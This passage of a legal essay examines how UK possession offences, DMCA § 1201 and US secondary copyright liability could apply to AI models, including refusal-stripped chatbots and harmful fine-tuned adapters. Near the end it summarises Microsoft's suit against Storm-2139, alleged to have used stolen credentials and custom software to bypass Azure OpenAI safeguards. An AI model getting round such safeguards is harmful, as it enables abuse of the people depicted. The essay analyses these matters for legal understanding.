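Thieves can steal a keyless car with electronic devices, for example by relaying the signal from a key inside the owner's house. London's Metropolitan Police estimates that such devices are involved in about 60% of the city's vehicle thefts. The head of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research body, said that police had struggled to act against people caught with these devices unless they could link them to a specific reported crime (Insurance Edge, *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices*, 2026). Section 25 does not require such a link, as *Ellames* shows, but it is hard to prove what the holder intended without one.

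Parliament responded with section 149 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to possess, import, make, adapt or supply an electronic device in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it to steal a vehicle, steal from one, or take one without authority. The maximum sentence is five years. Defendants have a defence if they "did not intend or suspect" that the device would be used in this way.

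Section 150 sets out who has to prove what:

1. The prosecution proves that the defendant had the device and that the circumstances were suspicious enough.
2. The defendant points to some evidence of an innocent state of mind, such as records of a business that supplies legitimate devices.
3. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did intend or suspect criminal use.

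The defendant has what lawyers call an evidential burden, which means producing enough evidence to make innocence a real issue, without having to persuade the court. Supporters of the law have sometimes described it as harsher than this. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the minister Lord Katz telling the House of Lords that the offence placed the burden on the defendant "to prove" the lack of criminal intention, whereas section 25 placed it on the prosecution. But under section 150, a defendant who raises a real doubt must be acquitted.

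The policing minister, Diana Johnson, had justified this arrangement to a Commons committee by arguing that the devices have few legitimate uses and that defendants are well placed to explain facts about their own business (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, 2025). She also wanted to reach people who keep just enough distance from a theft to avoid the existing law.

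Her second reason is stronger than her first. The government wanted Section 149 to cover future inventions, so the section names no devices and applies to laptops and phones as well as signal relays. The claim that such devices have few legitimate uses is not true of a laptop, so an innocent owner has to rely on the requirement of suspicious circumstances.

Courts have interpreted a similar test in a case about digital files. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess an article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Prosecutors used it against five young men who had downloaded extremist propaganda and allegedly planned to train in Pakistan and fight in Afghanistan. In *R v Zafar* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because the judge had not told the jury to look for a direct connection between the files and an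 intended act of terrorism. Section 149 refers to the device's use, so it already requires much of that connection.

The vehicle offence still had no start date in August 2026. In *Crime and Policing Act 2026 what changes await further enactment*, the law firm DWF lists it among the measures awaiting further steps, although some industry announcements described it as already in force.

### Controlling who receives a tool

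A legislature can also avoid questions of intent by restricting who may receive a tool. A US federal statute, 39 U.S.C. § 3002a, allows locksmithing devices to be mailed only to lock manufacturers or distributors, genuine locksmiths or repossessors, and vehicle manufacturers or dealers. The statute defines these devices partly by design, including tools "designed to manipulate the tumblers in a lock", but whether a particular mailing is lawful depends on the recipient. A seller can mail a set of picks to a locksmith but not to a hobbyist, even an honest one. The law covers only the mail, so the seller can still use a private courier.

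Britain's new rules on SIM farms go further. A SIM farm is a device that can use five or more SIM cards to make calls or send messages, and fraudsters use them to send scam texts in bulk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess one unless the defendant can "prove" a good reason or lawful authority. The listed reasons include broadcasting, public transport and freight tracking. This offence has no equivalent of section 150, so the defendant has to persuade the court that the reason is probably true. The penalty is only a fine.

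Before handing over a SIM farm, suppliers must take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the recipient has a good reason for wanting it. They must also record the recipient's name and address and the checks they made.

Ministers can extend these rules to other articles that they consider "made or adapted for use in perpetrating fraud" through electronic communications. The definition of an article includes information in electronic form, so a language model fine-tuned to write scam emails could qualify. A minister would decide what the model was designed for after consulting the people likely to be affected. If the model were listed, anyone who possessed it would need a good reason. The chatbot with its refusals removed would be harder to list because its maker added no training in fraud.

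### Someone who downloads the security-testing model

None of the burglary laws fits the security-testing model directly. Breaking into a computer is not burglary, and section 25 exempts people at home, where many would download a model. Section 149 covers vehicle crime and refers to a "device", but unlike the fraud provisions, it does not expressly include electronic information. A laptop running the model to attack cars might count as a device, but the file alone probably would not.

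Suppose a legislature applied the Model Penal Code's wording to computer break-ins. The model would not be "specially made" for crime, since its maker trained it for authorised testers. A prosecutor could cite the security company's report on thieves to argue that the model was commonly used for crime, but the downloader's purpose would still decide the case.

The evidence that exposes burglars is less useful here. A download at 3 a.m. from a bedroom is not suspicious. Security testers use many of the same programs as thieves and also encrypt their files, so concealment proves little. The best evidence is whether the owners of the target systems agreed to a test. A contract with a client would support the downloader, while stolen passwords and a list of companies that had never heard of the downloader would support the prosecution. *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle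 theft*, from the British vehicle crime partnership NVCRP, similarly gives approved security testing as an example of a legitimate purpose for holding car-theft devices. That phrase is not in section 149, but proof of approval would be good evidence for the defence.

This evidence may also appear late. A man with a crowbar behind a shop has shown his intent before he breaks in, but a thief with a model may do nothing revealing until he attacks a system, and by then he may have committed a more serious crime than possession. A legislature could let courts presume intent from the download, as Virginia does from possession of burglary tools. In the United States, a conviction based on little more than that presumption would probably fail the *Ulster County* test, because nobody knows what proportion of downloaders are thieves.

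Restricting who can receive the model would avoid the need to guess at intent. The maker could send it only to security firms that had proved their identity, and keep a record, as a SIM farm supplier must. This would shut out students and hobbyists, and it would work only until one recipient published a copy.

### The publisher who never meets the user

An intent rule can apply to a thief before any theft, but it usually doesn't apply to the person who supplied the tool. The maker of the security-testing model has a copy but does not plan to break into anything, so section 5.06 of the Model Penal Code would not apply. New York's burglary tool statute is slightly broader because it also covers a holder who knows that "some person" intends to use the tool for a crime. That clearly includes someone minding a burglar's tools, but it is much less clear whether it includes a publisher who has read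 that unidentified thieves use its model.

During the Lords debate, the Conservative peer Lord Davies warned that organisers of the trade in car-theft devices arrange their business so that they never possess one. He proposed an amendment creating an offence of being "concerned in" supplying them. Katz replied that the bill already covered anyone this would catch, and Davies withdrew the amendment. For AI models, any such gap would matter most for people who promote a criminal model that someone else hosts, because the person who uploads the model does possess and supply it.

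A supply offence based on suspicion could reach that uploader, but it might reach too many others. Suppose 10,000 people download the security-testing model and one in 1,000 is a thief. On average, ten of them will be thieves, and the chance of none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the test is whether the maker suspects that anyone will use the model for crime, the maker can hardly deny it, even though 99.9% of users are honest. But the maker has a good defence if the test concerns a particular copy, because the risk that it will go to a thief is only 0.1%. For a device sold to one customer, the two tests are the same. A legislature that extended section 149 to software would have to choose between them, or ask what users in general are likely to do, as the Supreme Court did for drug pipes.

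## Anti-circumvention law: three tests for tools that break copy protection

Who holds a tool and what they plan to do with it matter much less in American copyright law than in burglary law. Film studios, record companies and game publishers put digital locks on their works, and in 1998 Congress protected those locks in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Its main provision, 17 U.S.C. § 1201 (reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121*), forbids breaking certain locks and trading in tools for breaking them.

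Section 1201 covers two kinds of lock. Access controls, such as the encryption on a film disc, restrict access to a work, while copy controls let people watch or listen but limit what they can copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that only breaking an access control is unlawful in itself, although the copying that follows breaking a copy control may infringe copyright. The ban on trading in tools applies to both kinds, in subsection (a)(2) for access controls and (b)(1) for copy controls.

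### Any one of three tests is enough

Both subsections forbid making, importing, providing or otherwise trafficking in any technology, product, service, device, component "or part thereof" that meets one of three tests:

- its maker primarily designed or produced it to circumvent a protective measure;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention;
- the seller markets it for circumvention, or someone acting in concert with the seller does so with the seller's knowledge.

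Each test calls for different evidence. For the first, a copyright owner would look for specifications, source code and emails between engineers. The second concerns the market, so sales figures and user surveys matter more than the maker's intent. A lawful use that exists only in theory does not protect a tool, and a real one may not either if hardly anyone cares about it. It is less clear how a court should measure commercial significance when a tool is free, as most open-weight models are. The third test depends on advertisements, product names and instructions.

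Under the third test in § 1201, advertising alone can make a sale unlawful, even if the tool has many honest uses. In the drug paraphernalia law, advertising is only one of eight factors that help a court decide how customers are likely to use an item. But the third test covers only advertising by the seller or someone working with the seller, so strangers' comments online would not count. Customs officials relied partly on such comments when they kept the Solopipe out of the country.

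In a civil suit, a copyright owner generally doesn't have to prove that the seller knew the tool was illegal, but prosecutors seeking criminal penalties must show that the defendant acted wilfully and for financial gain. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer charged over software that removed restrictions from electronic books. Prosecutors later dropped the case against him and tried his employer, ElcomSoft. A jury acquitted the company in 2002, after its managers testified that they had not thought the program was illegal.

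### DeCSS and code as speech

Studios encrypt films on DVD with the Content Scramble System, or CSS, and manufacturers need a licence to make players that can decrypt them. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and two others studied a licensed player and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a disc so that a computer can copy the film. Eric Corley posted the program on the website of his magazine for hackers, and eight studios sued him.

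The trial judge found that DeCSS clearly met the first test. Corley's side argued that programmers had written it to help build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. The judge considered this irrelevant because the program's purpose was to decrypt CSS, whatever the reason for wanting to do that.

A design purpose is far easier to prove under § 1201 than under the laws on drug pipes or burglary tools, because § 1201 covers a technical function, which an expert can find in the code. If a law instead banned tools "designed for fraud", the purpose to be proved would be something people do with a tool's output, and the code may show no sign of it. A legislature that wanted an easily provable test for AI models could copy § 1201 and ban software primarily designed to remove a model's refusals. The drawback, as under § 1201, is that the maker's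 good reasons would not count.

Corley also argued that the First Amendment protected his right to publish the program. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, because programmers read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do things. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key, and observed that a program acts as soon as someone runs it, while a recipe has no effect until a person reads it and decides to cook. Because the DMCA targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed, the court applied a moderately demanding test. It found that the restriction passed, because it served a substantial government interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

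The order against Corley also stopped him from linking to other sites that offered DeCSS. For links, the trial judge had required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and created the link to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution required a standard that strict. A similar rule would matter for websites that list AI models stored elsewhere.

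Model weights have a weaker claim to be speech than DeCSS had, because almost nobody learns anything by reading them. But *Corley* does not settle whether a government can restrict weights, because a language model produces new sentences, whereas DeCSS produced an unlocked film. A law that bans a model because of the content of those sentences is content-based, and American courts review such laws much more strictly.

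### Judging the part instead of the whole

In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a company that sold DVD-copying software asked a federal court in California to declare the software lawful. The court ruled against the company because one part of the software existed only to get past CSS encryption, and § 1201 covers any "part" of a product. The software also had many honest uses, such as copying home videos and other unencrypted discs, or making a spare copy of a film that children might scratch. The court held that what customers later did with their copies was not a defence.

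The drug paraphernalia law does not include the words "or part thereof." Under a statute with those words, a court could routinely examine a model's alteration on its own. The maker of the refusal-stripped chatbot could still point to the lawful requests that the alteration makes possible.

RealNetworks, a software company, held a licence for CSS. Its RealDVD program saved a film to the customer's computer in encrypted form and limited how many computers could play it. The company presented the program as a way for families to store films they already owned. In *RealNetworks v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009), a California federal court still barred sales of RealDVD while the case went on. The licence allowed RealNetworks to decrypt a film while the disc was in the drive, but not to make a lasting copy that would play without the disc.

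The company's own records badly weakened its defense. Some studios had further protected their discs with deliberate errors that confuse copying software but that an ordinary player never reaches. RealNetworks argued that its product read these discs just as a player would. But the records showed that its engineers had treated the errors as obstacles to copying and that the company had paid an outside firm to help overcome them. The judge accepted that storing a personal backup might well be fair use under copyright law, but held that selling the tool was still unlawful. RealNetworks settled in 2010 and abandoned the product.

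For AI models, similar records would include the list of training examples and the tests a developer ran after fine-tuning. A developer who repeatedly tested how well a model wrote scam emails, and kept training it until the emails improved, would struggle to argue that the ability was accidental. A hobbyist who works alone may leave no such records.

The exceptions for researchers are narrow. Section 1201 allows people to test a computer's security with its owner's authorisation, and to make and distribute tools for the "sole purpose" of such testing. If a legislature used the same words for AI, the maker of the security-testing model could point to the model's description, which limits its use to authorised work. A court might still doubt that testing was the sole purpose once the maker had read that thieves were using the model and left it online.

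### When there is no protected lock

The three tests apply only if the tool gets past a measure that the law protects. Chamberlain made garage door openers with software that accepted a constantly changing code. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the doors without the right code. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit rejected Chamberlain's claim because customers who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, and opening one's own garage does not infringe copyright. The court required a reasonable connection between the access a tool provides and the rights copyright protects.

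Appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff suing over an access control must show a connection with infringement. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2010 that the plaintiff does not have to show any. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of a case about collecting data from search results, reports that the New York court declined to choose between the two positions.

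Recent disputes about data for training AI have produced a clearer account of what counts as an access control. Record companies accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of downloading their recordings from YouTube with software that gets around a "rolling cipher". As they describe it, each video has a visible web page and a hidden address for the file itself, and YouTube scrambles the hidden address with a formula that changes from time to time. A federal judge in Massachusetts allowed this claim to proceed in August 2026. Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026) draws three principles from earlier cases:

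- A measure can control access even if the public can easily see the work in the authorised way. Anyone may watch a DVD on a licensed player, and CSS is still an access control.
- A measure does not control access if another route to the work is open. The printer company Lexmark lost on this ground in 2004, because anyone who bought one of its printers could read the program directly from the printer's memory.
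- A person who uses the authorised process without permission has not circumvented it. In one case, a company that logged in to a competitor's website with someone else's password did not violate § 1201.

It also matters whether the copyright owner authorised the lock. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its search results, and it sued SerpApi, a company that collects those results for customers. The judge dismissed the complaint in July (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). Many search results contain nothing under copyright, and § 1201 does not apply to those. For the rest, Google had not alleged that the copyright owners authorised it to install the system. The judge gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026, *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results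 Dismissed*). Google did so, and SerpApi moved to dismiss the amended complaint on 24 August (SerpApi, 2026).

Reddit did better against SerpApi in a case that also concerned SearchGuard. Loeb & Loeb report that the New York judge thought SearchGuard could be an access control, and compared it to a door that opens only for residents whose faces it recognises. Reddit had described its agreements with Google in detail, and the judge held that a copyright owner only has to authorise protective measures in general. Nobody disputed that SerpApi had designed or marketed its tool for circumvention. The judge dismissed Reddit's claim under subsection (b)(1), however, because SearchGuard restricts access but does not limit copying afterwards.

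A request alone does not count as a technological measure. In December 2025 another New York judge rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had ignored instructions on its websites telling automated programs to stay away. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Ziff Davis had failed to show that such instructions were a technological measure.

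### youtube-dl and Yout

One of the programs Suno used is youtube-dl, a free tool for downloading videos. It resembles many open-weight models in that volunteers maintain it, anyone can copy it, and people use it for both journalism and piracy. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) asked GitHub, which hosted the code, to remove it. In its notice, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Suno & Udio Sound Fair Use Alarm in Yout vs. RIAA YouTube-Ripper Appeal*, the RIAA called circumvention "the clear purpose of this source code". As evidence, it pointed to the project's own test files, which used songs by Taylor Swift and other stars as examples.

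GitHub removed the project and restored it about three weeks later. Lawyers for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had written that the program doesn't break copy protection because it runs the same code that YouTube sends to every web browser. The developers also deleted the few lines of test code that used the songs, which removed some of the best evidence of the program's purpose without changing what it could do.

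No court ruled on that dispute. Saylor, writing almost six years later, still found it unclear how youtube-dl works. It may use a key that YouTube issues to everyone, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. Judges have also let similar claims over AI training proceed against ByteDance and Runway, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* and *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. These rulings decide only whether a complaint is plausible, not what the software does.

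*Yout v. RIAA* is the case most likely to produce an appellate ruling. The website Yout.com saves copies of YouTube videos. Its operator, Johnathan Nader, sued the RIAA in 2020 after the group had many of the site's links removed from Google (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*). He asked a Connecticut court to declare the service lawful. The court dismissed the case in 2022, and Nader appealed to the Second Circuit with support from GitHub and the EFF.

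Yout and the RIAA disagree about what it means to control access. In a November 2025 filing that TorrentFreak (2025) published, Yout stressed that anyone with an internet connection can watch YouTube's videos and that the site has no "secret key" like a DVD's. The RIAA replied, in a brief also available from TorrentFreak, that controlling access does not mean preventing it, and that gaining access to a work is different from viewing it.

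After the Supreme Court narrowed liability for customers' copyright infringement in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, Yout argued that its lawful uses should protect it. The RIAA answered that § 1201 is a separate rule and that a tool with lawful uses can still fail it. TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reports the RIAA's argument that Yout fails all three tests because it exists to save local copies, depends on that function for its income, and advertises itself as a stream recorder under a name taken from the first four letters of YouTube. The RIAA is right about the text of § 1201, which contains no test for substantial lawful uses. The Second Circuit had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

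### Leaving the key to the user

Yuzu was a free program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer. Nintendo encrypts the games, and Yuzu's developers left out the keys needed to decrypt them. Users had to supply their own, in principle by copying them from a console they owned. The developers could then say that they had published a software version of the console and that users were responsible for any breaking of the copy protection.

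Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, in February 2024. It argued that Yuzu itself decrypted games whenever someone played them, wherever the keys came from, and that the project's website directed users to instructions for extracting the keys. Tropic Haze settled within about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million, stop work and accept a court order stating that software of this kind violates § 1201 if it works only with keys that users add without authorisation.

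That order carries little weight as precedent, because the parties agreed on its wording and no judge heard arguments against it. A defendant with more money might have argued that a key from the user's own console is an issued key, and that using it is more like borrowing a password than picking a lock. The studios' victories over DVD software weigh against that argument, because the customers in those cases owned the disc but only licensed players had authority to decrypt it.

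An AI project could work the same way, with a developer publishing fine-tuning software and leaving users to supply the criminal training data. Fine-tuning software has so many lawful uses that the first two tests would rarely apply to it. As with Yuzu, a plaintiff would do best to look at the instructions. General documentation wouldn't help the plaintiff's case, but a guide to finding and preparing illegal data would be strong evidence that the publisher was marketing the software for training on such data.

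Yuzu remained online after the settlement. Because its code was open, other programmers soon released their own versions, known as forks, under names such as Suyu. Nintendo later had GitHub take down more than 8,000 copies. Offering a fork to the public is also illegal trafficking, but a settlement binds only the people who signed it and those acting with them, so the copyright owner has to find each new publisher. Copies of an open-weight model would spread in the same way.

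### Splitting a tool into innocent parts

After losing in court, 321 Studios removed the part of its software that decrypted CSS and sold the rest, which was ordinary copying software. Customers could combine it with a free decryption program from elsewhere, whose developers were often anonymous or abroad. Customers who did this had the same ability as before, but no single seller had supplied all of it.

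The abuse-image adapter and its base model divide in a similar way. If a legislature rewrote § 1201 so that its three tests referred to producing CSAM instead of breaking copy protection, the adapter's maker could point out that the file produces nothing on its own. The base model's developer could reply that the model makes landscapes and advertisements and that somebody else added the ability to produce CSAM.

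Section 1201 can be used to rebut the first argument but not the second. It covers a "component, or part thereof", and the decryption code in *321 Studios* was unlawful even though it needed the rest of the software to make a usable copy. A court would therefore judge the adapter alone. The adapter meets the first test because its maker chose abuse photographs as training data, and the second because it has no known lawful use. A tool is unlawful if it meets any one of the tests, so the neutral name, which would help only with the third, would not make the adapter lawful.

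The base generator meets none of the three tests. Its developer did not design it for abuse images, it has a large lawful market, and neither the developer nor anyone acting with it advertises it for crime. Under Section 1201, electronics makers also need not design their products to respond to any particular protective measure, as long as the products do not otherwise fall within the ban. Under a similar rule for AI, leaving out a safeguard would not by itself make a developer a trafficker.

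Merging the adapter into the base model would make the evidence harder to collect, because the result is a single general-purpose file and the criminal part is a set of small changes spread through its weights. The words "part thereof" would still cover those changes, but an expert would need a copy of the original base model to isolate them. If someone instead split a harmful alteration among several files that each had a plausible lawful use, a court that judged each file separately might acquit all the publishers. The prosecution would then need messages or instructions showing that the publishers had planned for the files to be combined.

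Judging a product by its parts can also restrict too much. A large program may contain one minor component that meets a test, and in *321 Studios* the whole product was off the market until the company removed that component. The maker of an AI model often can't remove an ability as quickly or cleanly as a software company can delete a component.

### Whether a model's refusals count as a lock

Section 1201 protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work. A refusal somewhat resembles a lock, since it blocks an answer the model could give, but it is hard to say what work it protects. It does not protect the weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and read, so the *Lexmark* principle applies. Copyright also may not cover weights at all, because an algorithm sets their values. The blocked answer does not exist yet, and American courts do not recognise copyright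 in text that a machine wrote without a human author.

A refusal also has no authorised way past it. An access control is defined as requiring "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" with the copyright owner's authority. A DVD player has a key and SearchGuard admits human visitors, but an ordinary chatbot has no password that turns a refusal into an answer. If a company let approved researchers switch refusals off, those refusals would come closer to meeting the definition, though the company would still have to identify a copyrighted work that they protect.

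A further obstacle to applying this law is that the maker of the refusal-stripped chatbot would probably have had permission to change the weights. Circumvention means getting past a measure without the copyright owner's authority, and licences for open-weight models commonly allow users to modify them. If the base model's policy forbade removing refusals, the base model's developer might have a claim for breach of the licence, but that is different from a claim for trafficking in a lock-breaking tool.

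Section 1201 might apply only where a model has memorised copyrighted text. Developers train some models to decline requests for the full lyrics of a song. Subsection (b)(1) protects any measure that "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, and such a refusal does limit copying. A person who advertised a model altered to remove these refusals as a way to print any song in full might therefore be liable under the marketing test. This would protect songwriters but would not address models that help with fraud.

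Researchers who test AI models have still worried about § 1201. In the 2024 round of a process that grants temporary exemptions every three years, they requested one for research on generative AI. The Librarian of Congress refused because law and policy were still developing, according to Open Casebook's *Week 11*. An exemption would have had limited use because these exemptions cover circumvention but not the distribution of tools.

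### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried to use § 1201 against people who got past the safeguards on an AI service. In December 2024, it sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in a Virginia federal court. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials and custom software to enter the company's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. Some members allegedly supplied the tools and access, and others used them to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. According to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), the named developers live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

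The complaint combines the DMCA with claims under laws on computer hacking, trademarks and racketeering, and two claims under Virginia law. The hacking claim fits the facts best, because the group allegedly entered Microsoft's computers without permission. The DMCA claim involves two separate barriers, the credentials that let customers in and the safeguards that stop them from making certain images.

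The credentials are a plausible access control because users need them to reach Microsoft's copyrighted software. But the group allegedly used real, stolen credentials, and under Saylor's third principle that is misuse of the authorised process, not circumvention. This is open to dispute, because a California federal court decided in 2010 that using passwords without permission can violate § 1201. Microsoft also alleges that the group designed its software specifically to bypass the safeguards, which would satisfy the first test if the safeguards qualified as a protected measure. But the safeguards exist to block harmful images, which are not existing copyrighted works.

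A judge let Microsoft seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Courts usually make such orders at the start of a case, before the defendants have responded, so the seizure gives little indication of whether the DMCA claim would succeed. Microsoft dropped its claims against an Illinois resident to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case, but it kept the right to bring them again. No published ruling appears to have decided whether the safeguards on an AI service count as a protected measure under § 1201.

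## From the video recorder to Cox v. Sony: products with lawful uses

Section 1201 does not protect a tool just because it has lawful uses. Ordinary copyright law gives suppliers much more protection against lawsuits over their customers' copying. The Copyright Act does not specify when a supplier is responsible for such copying, so judges wrote the rules, partly by borrowing from patent law.

In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa traces these rules to *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911). Kalem filmed scenes from the novel *Ben-Hur* without permission and sold the film to distributors, and theatres showed it to paying audiences. The Supreme Court held Kalem responsible for the showings because Kalem had advertised the film for that use, which was also its most obvious use. The Court noted that in earlier cases about liquor sellers,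 merely knowing or supposing that a buyer planned something unlawful had not been enough to make the seller responsible.

In 1971 the Second Circuit adopted a broader test, which other appeals courts followed until 2026. Anyone who knew of infringing activity and induced it, caused it or "materially contributed" to it could be liable. A separate doctrine, vicarious liability, covers people who can supervise the infringement and profit directly from it, even if they do not know about it.

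### *Sony* and the Betamax

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape the studios' television programmes. Sony won at trial but lost in the Ninth Circuit. Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial, and stores had sold about 10 million by the time the Supreme Court first heard the case in January 1983. The justices initially voted 5–4 against Sony. Then Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered, the Court heard the case again, and in January 1984 it ruled 5–4 for Sony.

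Justice John Paul Stevens took the rule in *Sony v. Universal* from patent law. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(c), someone who sells a component of a patented invention is liable if they know it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. The section exempts staple articles, meaning ordinary goods suitable for substantial noninfringing use. Stevens reasoned that selling a copying machine was likewise lawful if the machine was merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

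He identified two such uses. The first was taping a programme to watch later when the copyright owner did not mind. Representatives of four major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers testified that they did not object to this. The second was the same kind of taping when the copyright owner did object, which the majority held was fair use.

The word "capable" makes this rule easier for suppliers to satisfy than the drug paraphernalia law, under which a court considers what customers will probably do with a pipe. A video recorder could pass the *Sony* test even if most owners used it unlawfully. But the Court's majority did not say how much lawful use is "substantial", and Ochoa points out that it worded the standard differently in three consecutive sentences.

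### *Grokster* and evidence of intent

Napster, an early music-sharing service, kept a central index of the files on its users' computers. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit found it probably liable, partly because it could use the index to find infringing files and exclude the people who shared them. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software that worked without a central index. They could not control the software after people downloaded it, much as a developer can't control an open-weight model. The Ninth Circuit ruled for them because the software was capable of lawful uses.

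The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It explained that *Sony* only stops courts from inferring a guilty intention from a product's design or distribution alone. If other evidence shows that the supplier wanted customers to infringe, the product's lawful uses are no defence. The Court called this inducement. A distributor is liable if it aims to get people to infringe with its product and reveals that aim through clear statements or other active steps. The Court inferred such an aim from three kinds of evidence:

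- Both companies set out to attract former Napster users, a known source of demand for infringement.
- Neither company tried to develop filters or other ways to reduce infringement.
- Both companies earned money from advertisements shown to active users, so heavier use brought in more revenue.

The Court warned that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself. An extract from the opinion, hosted on MIT OpenCourseWare, describes more direct evidence. When users emailed the companies about trouble playing copyrighted films they had downloaded, the companies replied with guidance.

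The justices disagreed on whether the software would have passed the *Sony* test without this evidence. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three of them, thought it would have. He noted that about 10% of the files seemed to be lawful, close to the share of home taping that copyright owners had authorised in *Sony*, which was about 9%. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to decide the case for the companies. The other three took no position.

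### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox*

Over two years, the internet provider Cox Communications received at least 163,148 notices that subscribers were sharing copyrighted music, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Its thirteen-step policy began with polite warnings and could end with disconnection, but Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

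Sony, the defendant in the video recorder case, and other record companies sued Cox. A jury awarded them $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability because Cox charged a flat fee and earned nothing extra from infringement, and it ordered a new trial on damages. But it upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had continued to serve subscribers it knew were infringing to keep collecting their fees.

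On 25 March 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Copyright owners can prove that intention in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts as Grokster did.
2. The provider supplied a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one that is not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses.

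Neither applied to Cox. It had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions, and internet access has many lawful uses. The majority held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows some customers will infringe or fails to stop them.

The restriction to two routes was new. Ochoa points out that the majority took its definition of "tailored" from Ginsburg's opinion in *Grokster*, which spoke for only three justices, did not use that word and did not say there were only two routes. The majority's main reason for the restriction was that Congress usually says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's wrong. Since Congress had not done so in the Copyright Act, the majority would not go beyond the Court's precedents, which matched the two routes in the patent statute.

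Ochoa also objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a continuing service. Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it and could not tell which buyers would infringe, whereas Cox could disconnect a subscriber after repeated notices. Similarly, a developer that publishes a model's weights is in Sony's position, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is closer to Cox's. Under the majority's rule, the chatbot company's greater control does not by itself make it contributorily liable.

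### What Sotomayor would have kept

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with limiting liability to two routes. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other theories from the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The most important was aiding and abetting, which covers someone who helps another person commit a wrong and intends it to succeed. She wrote that the majority had closed off this possibility "without any meaningful explanation".

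A court applying her approach could sometimes infer intent from knowledge, if a supplier was substantially certain that its help would lead to infringement and provided it anyway. The record companies had not proved this about Cox. A notice identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also served hospitals, student housing and smaller internet providers with thousands of customers of their own.

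Sotomayor's approach could matter more for AI. Suppose a company hosts the refusal-stripped chatbot, reads a customer's message explaining a plan to sell pirated novels, and keeps helping that customer produce them. Her approach might make the company liable as an aider, because it would know what a particular person was about to do. Under the majority's rule, the company would be contributorily liable only if it had encouraged the plan or its service had no substantial lawful use.

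In 1998 Congress limited internet providers' liability for infringement on condition that, among other things, they adopted a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Sotomayor also warned that the decision would make this incentive obsolete, because providers have little reason to meet the condition if they face no realistic risk of liability anyway. Thomas replied that Congress had only created extra defences, which did not imply that providers would be liable without them.

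### The first AI cases after *Cox*

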